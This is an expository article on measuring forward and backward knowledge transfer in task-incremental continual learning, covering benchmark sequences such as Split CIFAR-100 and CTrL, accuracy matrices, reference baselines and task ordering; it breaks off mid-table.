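# Measuring forward and backward knowledge transfer in task-incremental learning

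## Learning tasks in sequence and the four kinds of transfer

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how models can learn from a changing stream of data without overwriting what they learned before. Most experiments split the stream into tasks and present them to the model one after another. Knowledge transfer is the effect of learning one task on the model's performance on another. It can run forward, from earlier tasks to later ones, or backward, from a new task to tasks the model has already learned, and in either direction it can help or harm.

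### One classifier, ten tasks

A common test case uses CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) randomly divides the classes into ten tasks of ten classes each. A neural network trains on the 5,000 training images of the first task, then on those of the second, and so on through the tenth. Unless the method stores old examples, the images of earlier tasks are no longer available once training moves on.

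In their network, shared layers turn an image into a list of numbers (its features), and each task has its own small output layer, or head, with one unit for each of the task's ten classes. The experimenter gives the network the task number along with each image. For an image from the fourth task, only the fourth head is active, and the network picks one of that task's ten classes. Task-incremental learning is defined by the model having the task number in testing as well as in training. The network has to distinguish an apple from a bus only if both belong to the same task, and random guessing is right 10% of the time.

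Separate heads only partly protect the old tasks. Training on task four does not change the first head's weights, because the error on task-four images passes only through the fourth head. But it does change the shared layers, so the first head receives features it was not fitted to, and accuracy on the first task can change. (Van de Ven and colleagues froze the early, pre-trained layers, so the shared layers that changed in their case were two later ones of 2,000 units each.)

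In class-incremental learning, the model gets only the image and must choose among all the classes so far, as in the CIFAR-100 experiments of *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026). In domain-incremental learning, the model again isn't told the task, but every task has the same possible answers, as when the same objects appear under different lighting. The network that trained on the ten tasks in turn, with nothing done to prevent forgetting, averaged 61.43% accuracy when it knew the task and 7.71% when it had to choose among all 100 classes.

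Some researchers think that naming the task makes the problem too easy. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, call testing with the task label multi-head and testing without it single-head. If a network learns the ten handwritten digits in pairs, it must choose between 8 and 9 in a multi-head test on the last pair, but among all ten digits in a single-head test. They consider single-head testing more practical because the task label is extra supervision at test time, and with only one class per task, the label alone identifies the class.

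When the task is known, one can train a separate small network for each task and forget nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues compared this baseline with training one larger network on all ten tasks. The ten small networks, with as many parameters in total as the larger one, averaged 76.83%, while the larger network reached 78.78% when it trained on all the tasks at once. All eight continual-learning methods they ran in this setting beat plain sequential training, which reached 61.43%, but only two beat the small networks. They argue that beating the small networks requires transfer between tasks. The argument is not conclusive, because each small network has far fewer parameters, and a bigger network may learn a single task better with no help from the others. Still, the results show that when the model knows the task, avoiding harm is easy and benefiting from sharing is harder.

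### Forward and backward, helpful and harmful

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's tendency to quickly and drastically lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the new task, and nothing keeps them near the values that suited the old one. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

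Transfer between tasks can be forward or backward, and either kind can be positive or negative. Forward transfer is the influence of tasks already learned on a later task. It is positive if the model does better on the later task, or learns it more easily, than it would have without the earlier ones, and negative if it does worse. Backward transfer is the influence of a new task on earlier tasks. It is positive if performance on an old task rises and negative if it falls, as in forgetting.

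A pianist who takes up the violin can show all four kinds of transfer. Reading music and keeping time carry over, so the pianist learns the violin faster than a complete beginner would. This is positive forward transfer. But a 1 over a note means the thumb in piano music and the index finger in violin music, so for the first weeks the pianist makes mistakes that a beginner would not, which is negative forward transfer. Months of listening closely for pitch and phrasing on the violin may then improve the old piano pieces without any piano practice, which is positive backward transfer. If the pianist now plays a 1 on a piano score with the index finger, learning the violin has made their piano playing worse, which is negative backward transfer.

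All four kinds of transfer can happen in the same person, and a performance at the end shows only their combined effect. The same is true of the image classifier. The features it learned from the first four tasks may help it recognize some classes in the fifth and mislead it about others, but its accuracy on the fifth task reflects only the net effect. A measured transfer of zero can therefore mean that the tasks were unrelated or that help and harm were about equal.

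Much of the confusion in the subject arises because "forgetting" and "backward transfer" overlap in meaning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) introduced the standard transfer measures in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, where they write that large negative backward transfer "is also known as (catastrophic) forgetting". In this usage, forgetting is one end of the backward transfer scale. A year later, Chaudhry and colleagues measured forgetting separately, as the drop from the model's best result on a task, and objected that the 2017 score misses gains made along the way. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the backward transfer score itself the "forgetting rate", although a higher value is better under its formula. A reader who finds "forgetting: 3" in a results table therefore cannot tell from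 the word whether the model lost or gained three points, or from what starting point.

### Where the ideas come from

Psychologists had names for the two harmful kinds of transfer long before anyone trained a neural network. Proactive interference, in which older memories disturb newer ones, corresponds roughly to negative forward transfer. In 1892 John Bergström found an example when he had people sort two packs of cards in turn, and they sorted the second more slowly if the piles had changed places. Retroactive interference, in which newer memories disturb older ones, corresponds roughly to negative backward transfer, though van de Ven and colleagues say only that it is "probably most akin" to what happens in networks. Georg Elias Müller and Alfons Pilzecker studied it in 1900.

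In a 1959 experiment that became important to machine learning, Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance), then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that people forgot the first set of pairs fairly gradually as they learned the second.

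Thirty years later McCloskey and Cohen ran a similar experiment on a neural network, and it forgot abruptly. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. It even got worse in the first rounds at 2+1 and 1+2, which appeared in both sets. Researchers working with such networks had expected some interference, but not this much. Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier learning.

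French traces forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise to new inputs. Transfer between tasks depends on shared weights too, so giving each task its own network prevents interference but also stops tasks from helping each other.

Early researchers also found that the amount of forgetting depends on how one tests for it. McCloskey and Cohen tested whether the network still produced the right answer, while Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long it took to relearn the old material, a "savings" measure that goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on memory. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it quickly, although later work showed that not all forgetting is so easily reversed. French applies the same test to animals. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8, took as long to switch back to 40 as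 they had to switch to 8, with no sign of savings. In people, *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports catastrophic interference between movement tasks under some conditions but not others, which suggested that a motor skill can consolidate and become resistant to interference.

Meanwhile, other researchers were studying how earlier learning could help with later tasks. Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined continual learning as building ever more complicated skills on those already developed, and described an agent that carried its skills over to harder tasks and learned these "faster still". Sebastian Thrun used the term lifelong learning for the same goal, that a learner facing its *n*-th task should be able to reuse what it gathered in the previous *n* − 1.

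Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* measured forward transfer before the term was in use. The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Some of the learning methods also had 100 pictures of each of five other objects, including a bottle, a hat and a hammer, which could teach them how an object's appearance changes when it turns or the light shifts. Methods that did not use these extra pictures classified about 60% of test pictures correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the four methods that used them got about 75%, and the fourth got only 62%. With 20 training pictures, the advantage was smaller. A standard network reached 88.4%, and the best method with transfer reached 90.8%. Earlier learning helped most when the new task had little data, so an experiment that gives every task plenty of data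 may find little forward transfer even between closely related tasks.

Neither tradition measured transfer in both directions. McCloskey and Cohen tested the old task to see how much of it the network retained. Thrun tested only the new task, and because his methods could still use the old images while learning it, forgetting could hardly occur.

### From average accuracy to transfer

Interest in sequential learning revived in the 2010s with deep networks, and for several years papers mostly summarized a method by one number, its average accuracy over all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato criticized this practice in 2017. The average can hide large differences between models. Van de Ven and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two models both average 50%, although one learns the second of two tasks perfectly after completely forgetting the first, and the other learns the first perfectly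 but cannot learn the second at all.

Real results show the same thing less starkly. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, networks learned to read handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After five passes over the data of each task, a network with a separate input layer for each task averaged 59% accuracy at the end. A network that used elastic weight consolidation, a method that holds important weights near their old values, averaged 61%. These averages are similar, but the first network learned the tasks better and then forgot more. It had lost an average of 28 points on its earlier tasks since learning them, while the second had lost 11. These figures imply that the first network averaged about 86% on tasks it had just learned, and the second only about 71%.

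Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the model on every task after each stage of training, and reporting backward and forward transfer scores alongside average accuracy. They wrote that if two models have similar average accuracy, the one with more transfer is preferable. One of their experiments used CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes, with a separate head for each task.

A transfer score is the difference between two accuracies. Backward transfer compares the same network's accuracy on an old task before and after it learns a new one. Forward transfer has no such earlier score, because the network had not yet learned the task. Wang and colleagues define it by comparing accuracy on a task with and without help from an earlier one, and the accuracy without help has to come from a second network. This could be a network with its initial random weights or one trained only on this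 task, and the meaning of the score depends on which is used. Suppose a classifier scores 74% on its fifth task straight after training on it. If a network trained only on that task scores 70%, the first four tasks helped; if it scores 78%, they interfered. A network with random weights would score about 10%, so almost any classifier would appear to show forward transfer against that baseline.

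## Choosing a task sequence in which transfer can appear

A sequence for measuring transfer needs tasks that share something a network can reuse, and at least some tasks that a network learns poorly from their own data alone. If the tasks have nothing in common, even an ideal method will be no more accurate on a later task than a network of the same design trained only on that task (the single-task reference), so its transfer score will be zero. Transfer scores can also be near zero on closely related tasks if each has plenty of data, as Thrun's experiment suggested. Many commonly used sequences don't meet both requirements because researchers built them to study forgetting.

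### The usual sequences

Permuted MNIST starts from a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in one fixed way, and the shuffle differs between tasks. In a ten-task version run by Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, separate networks, one per task, averaged 98% accuracy, so transfer could add at most two points. The tasks are related, since they differ only in pixel order. A network that learned a new input layer for each task and froze everything after it also averaged 98%, with half the memory. Sharing can therefore save memory on this sequence, but it can hardly raise accuracy.

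Split CIFAR-100, the ten-task sequence described earlier, is harder, and separate networks averaged 82% on it. Veniat and colleagues' method decides for each new task which parts of the older networks to reuse. It reused nothing on either sequence, which they attribute to the tasks being fairly distinct and having plenty of data.

Split CIFAR-100 can show that earlier tasks speed up the start of learning on later ones. Veniat and colleagues recorded accuracy over the first five training batches of each task. Fresh networks averaged 11%, barely above chance, while a network that had frozen its features after the first task and trained only a new head averaged 21%. By the end of training, the fresh networks were more accurate than the frozen one, which averaged 57%. Split CIFAR-100 might also show gains in final accuracy if each task had fewer images, but with the full data, final accuracy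 mostly measures forgetting.

Rotated MNIST, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used, lets the experimenter set how similar two tasks are. Digits turned by 10 degrees look nearly the same as upright ones, while a 6 turned by 180 degrees looks like a 9. Like permuted MNIST, it leaves little room for improvement unless each task has few images or the training is short. Five-dataset sequences train a network on whole ten-class datasets one after another, typically CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), notMNIST (letters in many typefaces) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). These images are so different that the network can reuse little of what it learns, so the sequences mainly test whether learning a new dataset lowers accuracy on earlier ones.

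F-EMNIST and F-CelebA come from federated learning, which studies training on data spread over many people's devices. In F-EMNIST, each task is to recognize one writer's handwritten characters. In F-CelebA, each task is to decide whether one particular celebrity is smiling in a photograph. Because the job is the same for every person, what a network learns on one task can help with another, and that help is useful because each person supplies few examples. Researchers who want to demonstrate positive transfer tend to choose these sequences.

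They have two weaknesses. One person's data gives a small test set as well as a small training set, and if a writer's test set has 50 characters, a single character changes the accuracy by two points. And because all the tasks are alike, a method that shares everything can do well. Mixed sequences address the second weakness by interleaving similar and dissimilar tasks, for example F-CelebA tasks with Split CIFAR-100 tasks. A method then has to gain on the similar tasks without losing on the others. It makes sense to report the two groups separately, since a gain on one can cancel a loss on the other in the average.

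### CTrL

Veniat and colleagues designed the Continual Transfer Learning benchmark (CTrL) to test one property at a time. It has five short sequences, which they call streams, and one long one. In four of the short streams, the last task is a variant of the first, with four unrelated tasks in between as distractors. The fifth has no related tasks. Every task in the short streams has ten classes, and the table gives the number of training images.

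| Stream | First task | Tasks in between | Last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, 400 each | CIFAR-10, 400 |
| Knowledge update | CIFAR-10, 400 | The same four, 400 each | CIFAR-10, 4,000 |
| Changed inputs | MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, 4,000 | CIFAR-10, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, 400 each | The same digits on other colours, 50 |
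| Changed outputs | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, 400 each | CIFAR-10 with the class numbers shuffled, 400 |
| Plasticity | MNIST, 400 | Textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, 400 each | CIFAR-10, 4,000 |

The transfer score of a stream S with T tasks looks only at the last one:

Transfer(S) = (accuracy on task T after learning tasks 1 to T) − (accuracy on task T after learning task T alone)

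This is an after-training forward transfer measure, which a later section compares with alternatives. What counts as a good score depends on the stream. In the direct transfer, changed inputs and changed outputs streams, the last task has little data and the first task had at least ten times as much, so a good method should score well above zero. In the knowledge update and plasticity streams, the last task has 4,000 images and earlier tasks have little to add, so the best score one can expect is about zero, and a score below that indicates harm.

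Veniat and colleagues ran the methods below with the same network, a small variant of the ResNet-18 image classifier. The top row gives the single-task network's accuracy on the last task, and the other rows give each method's gain or loss relative to that accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Direct transfer | Knowledge update | Changed inputs | Changed outputs | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
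| Single-task network (accuracy) | 36% | 71% | 60% | 37% | 71% |
| Plain sequential training, separate heads | −1 | −14 | +2 | −6 | −15 |
| Features frozen after task 1, new head per task | +35 | −28 | −21 | +33 | −42 |
| All frozen after task 1, new input layer per task | +29 | −34 | +35 | −12 | −44 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | +35 | −29 | +27 | +31 | −43 |
| Experience replay | 0 | −24 | 0 | +13 | −20 |
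| Progressive networks | +29 | −17 | +10 | +25 | −15 |
| MNTDP | +36 | +1 | +2 | +33 | −1 |

Plain sequential training gained nothing on the direct transfer stream, although it had learned the same classes from 4,000 images five tasks earlier. Training on the distractor tasks had overwritten whatever would have helped, and it reached 35% on the last task compared with 72% on the first. Forgetting can therefore show up as missing forward transfer, even in a score that doesn't include performance on old tasks.

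Methods that hold the old weights in place had the opposite problem. Elastic weight consolidation gained 27 to 35 points when the last task resembled the first and had little data, but lost 29 and 43 points on the two streams that required a lot of new learning. The frozen networks could retrain only one layer, and they did well only when that layer suited the change in the task. If Veniat and colleagues had published only the direct transfer stream, freezing the features after the first task would have looked as good as any other method. Experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into training, gained only when the outputs changed.

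Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors proposes MNTDP, a method that divides its network into seven blocks. For each new task, MNTDP finds the earlier task whose features best classify the new images. It then tries several versions of that task's network, each with the first few blocks frozen and new ones trained above them, and selects the version that does best on validation images. The versions range from reusing everything but the head to reusing nothing. Because it can reuse nothing, MNTDP scores near zero where zero is the best possible result. It fails on changed inputs because the right move there is to replace the first block and keep the rest, and its search does not include that option. Progressive networks, which add a new network for each task and connect it to all the old ones, lost 15 points on the plasticity stream, where all the old features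 are irrelevant.

The 100-task stream tests whether the benefit builds up. Each task uses five classes from a randomly chosen dataset. A large task has 5,000 training images, or as many as the dataset allows, and a small one has 25 (five per class). Half of the first 33 tasks are small, as are three quarters of the next 33 and all of the last 34. Separate networks averaged 57% accuracy, and MNTDP averaged 75% with less than half the memory (102 against 244 megabytes). MNTDP never changes an old block, so its accuracy on a task stays the same after it learns the task. The 18-point gap is therefore forward transfer, averaged over the stream. A version of elastic weight consolidation suited to long streams averaged 27%, and a network that froze its features after the first task averaged 43%.

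Some published transfer scores compare networks with different architectures. Veniat and colleagues also tested HAT, a method that learns a mask over the network's units for each task. They used its existing code, which runs on an older architecture, AlexNet. HAT's direct transfer score of +6 is its accuracy of 42% minus the single-task ResNet's 36%. A single-task AlexNet might have scored more or less than 36%, so the +6 mixes the effect of the earlier tasks with the effect of the architecture. The same problem affects the AlexNet version of MNTDP.

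### How much depends on one draw

Each short stream uses a fixed choice of datasets in a fixed order, and the original results on these streams have no error bars. For the 100-task stream, Veniat and colleagues drew three instances, and the averages hardly varied. Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) reran the benchmark in *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*, averaging over three random seeds, "all using the same data". The spread between such runs reflects differences in the initial weights, but it does not show how the result would change with other tasks or images. This matters most for the stream with changed inputs, where the last task has only 50 training images.

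MNTDP's gain on direct transfer stayed positive in later reruns, though its size varied a lot. It was 36 points in the original paper, 20.7 in the rerun by Valkov and colleagues, and 15.1 in the rerun by Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) in *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow*. The result on changed inputs was more fragile: in the same order, a gain of 2 points, a loss of 0.6 and a gain of 16.4. The single-task reference differed too, at 60% in the original and 76.9% (standard deviation 4.9) in the rerun by Pham and colleagues. Because the reruns also changed the network and the training procedure, one cannot tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

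The ranking of methods also changed. In the rerun by Pham and colleagues, a form of experience replay that also stores the network's old outputs gained 28.1 points on direct transfer, well ahead of MNTDP, whereas plain replay had gained nothing in the original run. A result on CTrL is more convincing when it is large on the streams where a gain is possible and close to zero or better on the others. It is less convincing when it depends on a few points in one column.

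Valkov and colleagues drew three versions of each sequence in their benchmark, BELL, using different tasks in each, and averaged the results. BELL also includes a kind of transfer that CTrL lacks. Each task is to answer a yes-or-no question about two images, such as whether both digits are below five, so it combines a type of image with a rule. In one sequence, the last task combines the images from one earlier task with the rule from another and has only ten examples. MNTDP, which can reuse only one earlier network at a time, gained 11 points on that task, while a method that could combine blocks from different networks gained 46.

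### Which streams could reveal backward transfer

CTrL scores only the last task, so it misses any effect on the earlier ones. Backward transfer can appear in any stream where a later task provides information that an earlier one lacked, and the knowledge update stream is the clearest case. Its first task has 400 CIFAR-10 images, and its last has 4,000 images of the same ten classes. Networks trained on these tasks alone reached 37% and 71% accuracy. If a method transferred the new knowledge back perfectly, its accuracy on the first task would rise by about 34 points. The usual backward transfer score averages over all the earlier tasks, so if accuracy on the four distractor tasks didn't change, the score would be about 7 points.

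Valkov and colleagues treat the stream as a test of backward transfer, and they note that modular methods with frozen blocks cannot gain on it. Methods that keep changing their weights can gain, and in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021), experience replay scored +3.8 on average over the earlier tasks. A single-head version, which treated the repeated classes as the same classes, scored +6.0. That is close to the ceiling, but it is much like giving the first task more data, because the 4,000 new images train the same outputs that the first task uses. Pham and colleagues measured only +1.7 for replay with separate heads, and +4.6 for their own method, which adds a second network that learns general features without labels. Elastic weight consolidation scored −2.3.

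The other short streams leave less room for transfer. In the changed-inputs stream, accuracy on the first task is already 98%, so it can rise by at most two points. In the direct-transfer stream, the last task adds only 400 images to the 4,000 that the network has already seen, and in the plasticity stream the tasks are unrelated. The 100-task stream could show transfer that its published scores don't. For example, task 4 has 25 images of house numbers showing five different digits, and task 18 has 5,000 images that include four of those digits. An average over all hundred tasks would hide a gain on task 4 from learning task 18, but an average over only the small early tasks that are followed by a large related task would not.

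### How similarity affects transfer and forgetting

Making two tasks more alike does not always reduce the harm that learning one does to the other, as a model with only two weights shows. The model multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 0. In task 1, the input is always (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. Training changes only the weight whose input is nonzero, so the weights become (1, 0). In task 2, the input is (cos θ, sin θ) and the correct output is cos θ + sin θ, so the weights (1, 1) would solve both tasks. The angle θ sets how similar the tasks are.

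At 0 degrees, task 2 is the same as task 1 and there is nothing left to learn. At 90 degrees, task 2 uses only the second weight, and learning it leaves task 1 alone. At 45 degrees, the model answers 0.71 when it should answer 1.41, and training on task 2 corrects this by adding 0.5 to both weights. They become (1.5, 0.5), and the model now answers 1.5 on task 1, where it used to be right. For any angle, the squared error on task 1 after learning task 2 is

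forgetting = sin²θ · cos²θ

which is largest, at 0.25, when θ is 45 degrees. The sine is the amount that the model still has to learn on task 2, and the cosine is the share of the correction that spills over onto task 1. Forgetting requires both, so it peaks at intermediate similarity. The same pair of tasks also has forward transfer. At 45 degrees, learning task 1 cuts the squared error on task 2 from 2 to 0.5 before any training on it.

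The result holds only if one set of weights can solve both tasks. If task 2 had the same inputs as task 1 but required the opposite answers, the most similar inputs would cause the most forgetting. Separate heads remove much of this conflict, so shuffling the class numbers in CTrL's changed-outputs stream did little to reduce the gain of methods that kept their features.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found a similar peak in networks that learn their own features. In this setup, a student network learns to reproduce the labels that a teacher network gives to random inputs, and each of the two tasks has its own teacher. The experimenter can set the similarity of the tasks exactly, as the overlap between the teachers' first-layer weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The student had two hidden units and each teacher had one, so the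 student was big enough to learn both tasks perfectly. It had a separate head for each task and never saw the same example twice. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error over time when the input dimension is very large, and simulations with 10,000 input dimensions agreed closely with them.

Forgetting was worst at intermediate overlap. With unrelated teachers, performance on the first task held steady for a while after the switch and then got somewhat worse. With identical teachers, the error on the first task rose quickly at first, but the student recovered. Lee and colleagues suggest that the student can give each unrelated teacher its own hidden unit, and that partly overlapping teachers are harder to separate. Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier found the same peak in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it isn't limited to tiny networks. However, Lee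 and colleagues report that Doan and colleagues found more forgetting with greater similarity in networks whose first-layer weights hardly change during training.

Their results on learning the second task are more surprising. Just after the switch, higher overlap made the student learn the second task faster. Later every student reached a plateau, and only those whose two tasks were close to unrelated left it. The rest stayed stuck, although the same student starting from random weights would have learned the second teacher without trouble. They measure transfer as the fall in the error on the second task after the switch, which would be positive even if the first task had not helped at all. Transfer against a single-task reference depends instead on the comparison with random starting weights, and over long training it is negative for related tasks.

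Tasks can also be similar in the features they need or in how they combine them. Telling odd from even digits and telling digits up to 4 from larger ones can use the same features, combined differently. Counting blue squares and counting red circles can need different features but combine them the same way. Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately in wider networks. How fast the student started to learn the second task depended roughly on their sum. Forgetting started faster when the tasks combined their features in similar ways. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal. Even when both tasks used identical features and the student had separate heads, the way the first teacher combined features mattered for the second task, probably because it had influenced which features the student learned.

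Whether transfer is positive or negative depends not only on how similar two tasks are, but also on how they are similar, how long training lasts and whether the network's features can change. This is a reason to use a sequence with several levels of similarity, such as a range of rotation angles, and to measure transfer at more than one point in training. A sequence with only near-identical and unrelated tasks may miss the intermediate levels of similarity where forgetting is worst.

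### Varying the order

The same tasks in a different order can give a different result. In CTrL, for example, the knowledge update stream is the direct transfer stream with its first and last tasks swapped. Order can't affect separate networks, which averaged 56% on one stream and 57% on the other. Elastic weight consolidation averaged 52% over all tasks when the large CIFAR-10 task came first and 39% when it came last. For progressive networks the averages were 62% and 52%, and for MNTDP 67% and 61%. These methods build on their early features, so it helps to learn those from a lot of data. Elastic weight consolidation's transfer score on the last task also fell from +35 to −29, but mostly because the last task was a different one. Earlier learning can help a lot on a task with 400 images and hurt a lot on one with 4,000.

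Ten tasks have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an experimenter can run only a few. The simplest choice is to draw five or ten at random. Every method should be tested on the same orders, so that differences in order don't affect the comparison. Experimenters should report the variation between orders separately from the variation between random seeds, because averaging over more seeds doesn't correct for an unlucky order. In Split CIFAR-100, they can also randomly redraw the division of classes into tasks.

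It is more systematic to rotate the sequence, starting each run one task later and moving the skipped tasks to the end. With ten tasks, ten runs put each task in every position once. This separates the effect of a task's position from the effect of its difficulty, which is important for a score like CTrL's that depends only on the last task. But the second task still comes right after the first in nine of the ten runs, so the rotations barely test whether the second would help the first. Running the ten rotations in reverse as well fixes this but takes twenty runs per method. The single-task references need no extra runs, since a network trained on one task has no order to vary.

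## Running the sequence and recording the accuracies

The experimenter trains the network on one task at a time and, after each task, tests it on every task in the sequence, including those it has not yet trained on. For a sequence of T tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato record the results in a T × T accuracy matrix R, where R[i,j] is the test accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. The test images for each task stay the same throughout, so that any change in accuracy comes from the network and not from a new sample of images. If each task has its own output head, the experimenter must create all the heads, with random weights, before training starts so that later tasks can be tested.

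Bagus and Gepperth (2021), in *An Investigation of Replay-based Approaches for Continual Learning*, also test the network before any training, which adds a row at the top of the accuracy table. With 20 tasks, this makes 21 rounds of 20 tests. Someone interested only in forgetting could skip the tests on future tasks, but would have to rerun the sequence to get those accuracies later unless they had saved a copy of the network after each task.

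### An invented example

Suppose a network learns four tasks with two classes each, so random guessing is right half the time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | **0.80** | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| After task 2 | 0.84 | **0.78** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.76 | **0.88** | 0.53 |
| After task 4 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | **0.82** |
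| Untrained reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Single-task reference | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Joint reference | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The first four rows are the matrix R. Each row gives the network's accuracy on all four tasks at one point in the sequence. After task 2, it scores 0.84 on task 1 and 0.78 on task 2, and it is at chance on the two tasks it has not yet been trained on. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changes over the sequence. Accuracy on task 1 starts at 0.80, rises to 0.84 after task 2, falls to 0.70 after task 3 and recovers slightly to 0.74 after task 4. The diagonal, in bold, gives the accuracy on each task right after training on it. Entries below the diagonal are for tasks already learned, and entries above it are for later tasks.

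Average final accuracy (ACC) is the mean of the last row:

ACC = (0.74 + 0.81 + 0.86 + 0.82) / 4 = 0.8075

Mai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, compute the same average after each task, over the tasks learned so far. In the example, the averages are 0.80, 0.81, 0.78 and 0.8075, which are nearly flat even though accuracy on task 1 dropped by 14 points while the network learned task 3.

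### The three reference scores

Measuring the untrained reference requires only the extra round of testing. The reference helps show whether earlier tasks gave the network any ability on a new task before it trained on that task. Measuring the reference is better than assuming it equals chance. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's permuted-digits experiment, where chance is 10%, one network's untrained accuracy ranged from 5% to 14% across the 20 tasks.

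The single-task reference helps show whether the network learned a task better because it had learned others first. It requires training a fresh network on each task, which takes about as much computation as plain sequential training. Without it, a method can look good even when it does worse than training a separate network on each task. *Model Zoo* (2021) reports that small models trained separately beat most existing continual-learning methods on its benchmarks, in one case by more than 8%.

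The joint reference shows how much accuracy the network lost by learning the tasks in sequence instead of all at once. For task k, one trains a network on the data of tasks 1 to k together, as in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?* (2023). For the first task this is the same as the single-task reference, so both are 0.80 in the example. The joint reference requires the most training of the three, because every new task means training on all the old data again. Four tasks take ten tasks' worth of training, and 20 tasks take 210. A single joint model trained on all 20 tasks takes only 20 tasks' worth, but it can be compared only with the last row of R, not with the diagonal.

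Many researchers treat joint training as an upper bound on what a sequential learner can reach, and *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) describes it that way for task-incremental learning. Bagus and Gepperth point out that nobody has proved this, and that learning tasks in sequence might sometimes help. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments with rotated digits, their method, GEM, averaged 86% accuracy after a single pass over the data, while joint training averaged 83%. GEM stores and reuses some old examples, which may explain how it got more out of one pass.

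In the example, the network scores 0.78 on task 2 just after learning it, above the single-task reference (0.75) but below the joint reference (0.80).

### Making the single-task reference fair

A weak single-task reference makes earlier tasks look helpful when they were not. The reference network should have the same architecture as the network trained on the sequence, see the task's training images the same number of times, and get as many hyperparameter trials.

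Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's "independent" networks illustrate two problems a reference can have. They trained one network per task, each with a twentieth of the shared network's hidden units, or 5 per layer instead of 100 on the digit tasks. On the first permuted-digit task, the small network reached 18% and the full-size one 78%. No earlier task could have helped either network, so the 60-point gap reflects their difference in size. The small networks were also not fully independent, because the search over settings included starting each new network as a copy of the previous one, and this option performed best on all three datasets. The small network reached 56% on the 17th task, so the reference probably included forward transfer.

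On the first task, a sequential learner has no earlier tasks to draw on, so its accuracy should match the single-task reference apart from random variation, as it does in the invented example. If it doesn't, the two runs differ in something other than transfer.

Too little training weakens a reference in the same way. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) compares a model that learns to reconstruct brain scans from successive datasets with models trained from scratch on a reduced budget. The from-scratch models did badly on measures that compare images point by point, and the continual model beat them on most. On a measure of structural similarity, where the from-scratch models were competitive, the continual model was slightly worse under all three training methods. The paper warns against interpreting the first result as strong positive transfer.

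A reference can also be too strong. If each single-task network uses settings tuned to its own task while the sequential learner must use one setting for all tasks, the reference has an advantage unrelated to transfer.

The choice of which layers to train can also change how methods rank. *Same Methods, Different Rankings* (Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu, 2026) compared five continual-learning methods in the task-incremental setting, training anything from the last block of a ResNet-18 to the whole network, on five datasets with 11 task orders each. Agreement between the rankings at different depths, measured from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), averaged between 0.49 and 0.79 depending on the dataset, so changing the depth swapped the order of roughly 10 to 25% of the pairs of methods. The settings were not retuned for each depth, so some of the swaps may come from poorly chosen settings.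 Either way, a single-task network that trains all its layers is not a fair reference for a sequential learner that trains only some of them.

### How long to train on each task

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also ran their rotated-digit experiment with one and two passes over each task's data instead of five. The table gives ACC in percent and backward transfer (BWT) in percentage points. BWT is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from when each task was learned to the end of the sequence.

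| Method | ACC, 1 pass | ACC, 2 passes | ACC, 5 passes | BWT, 1 pass | BWT, 2 passes | BWT, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 83 | 87 | 89 | – | – | – |
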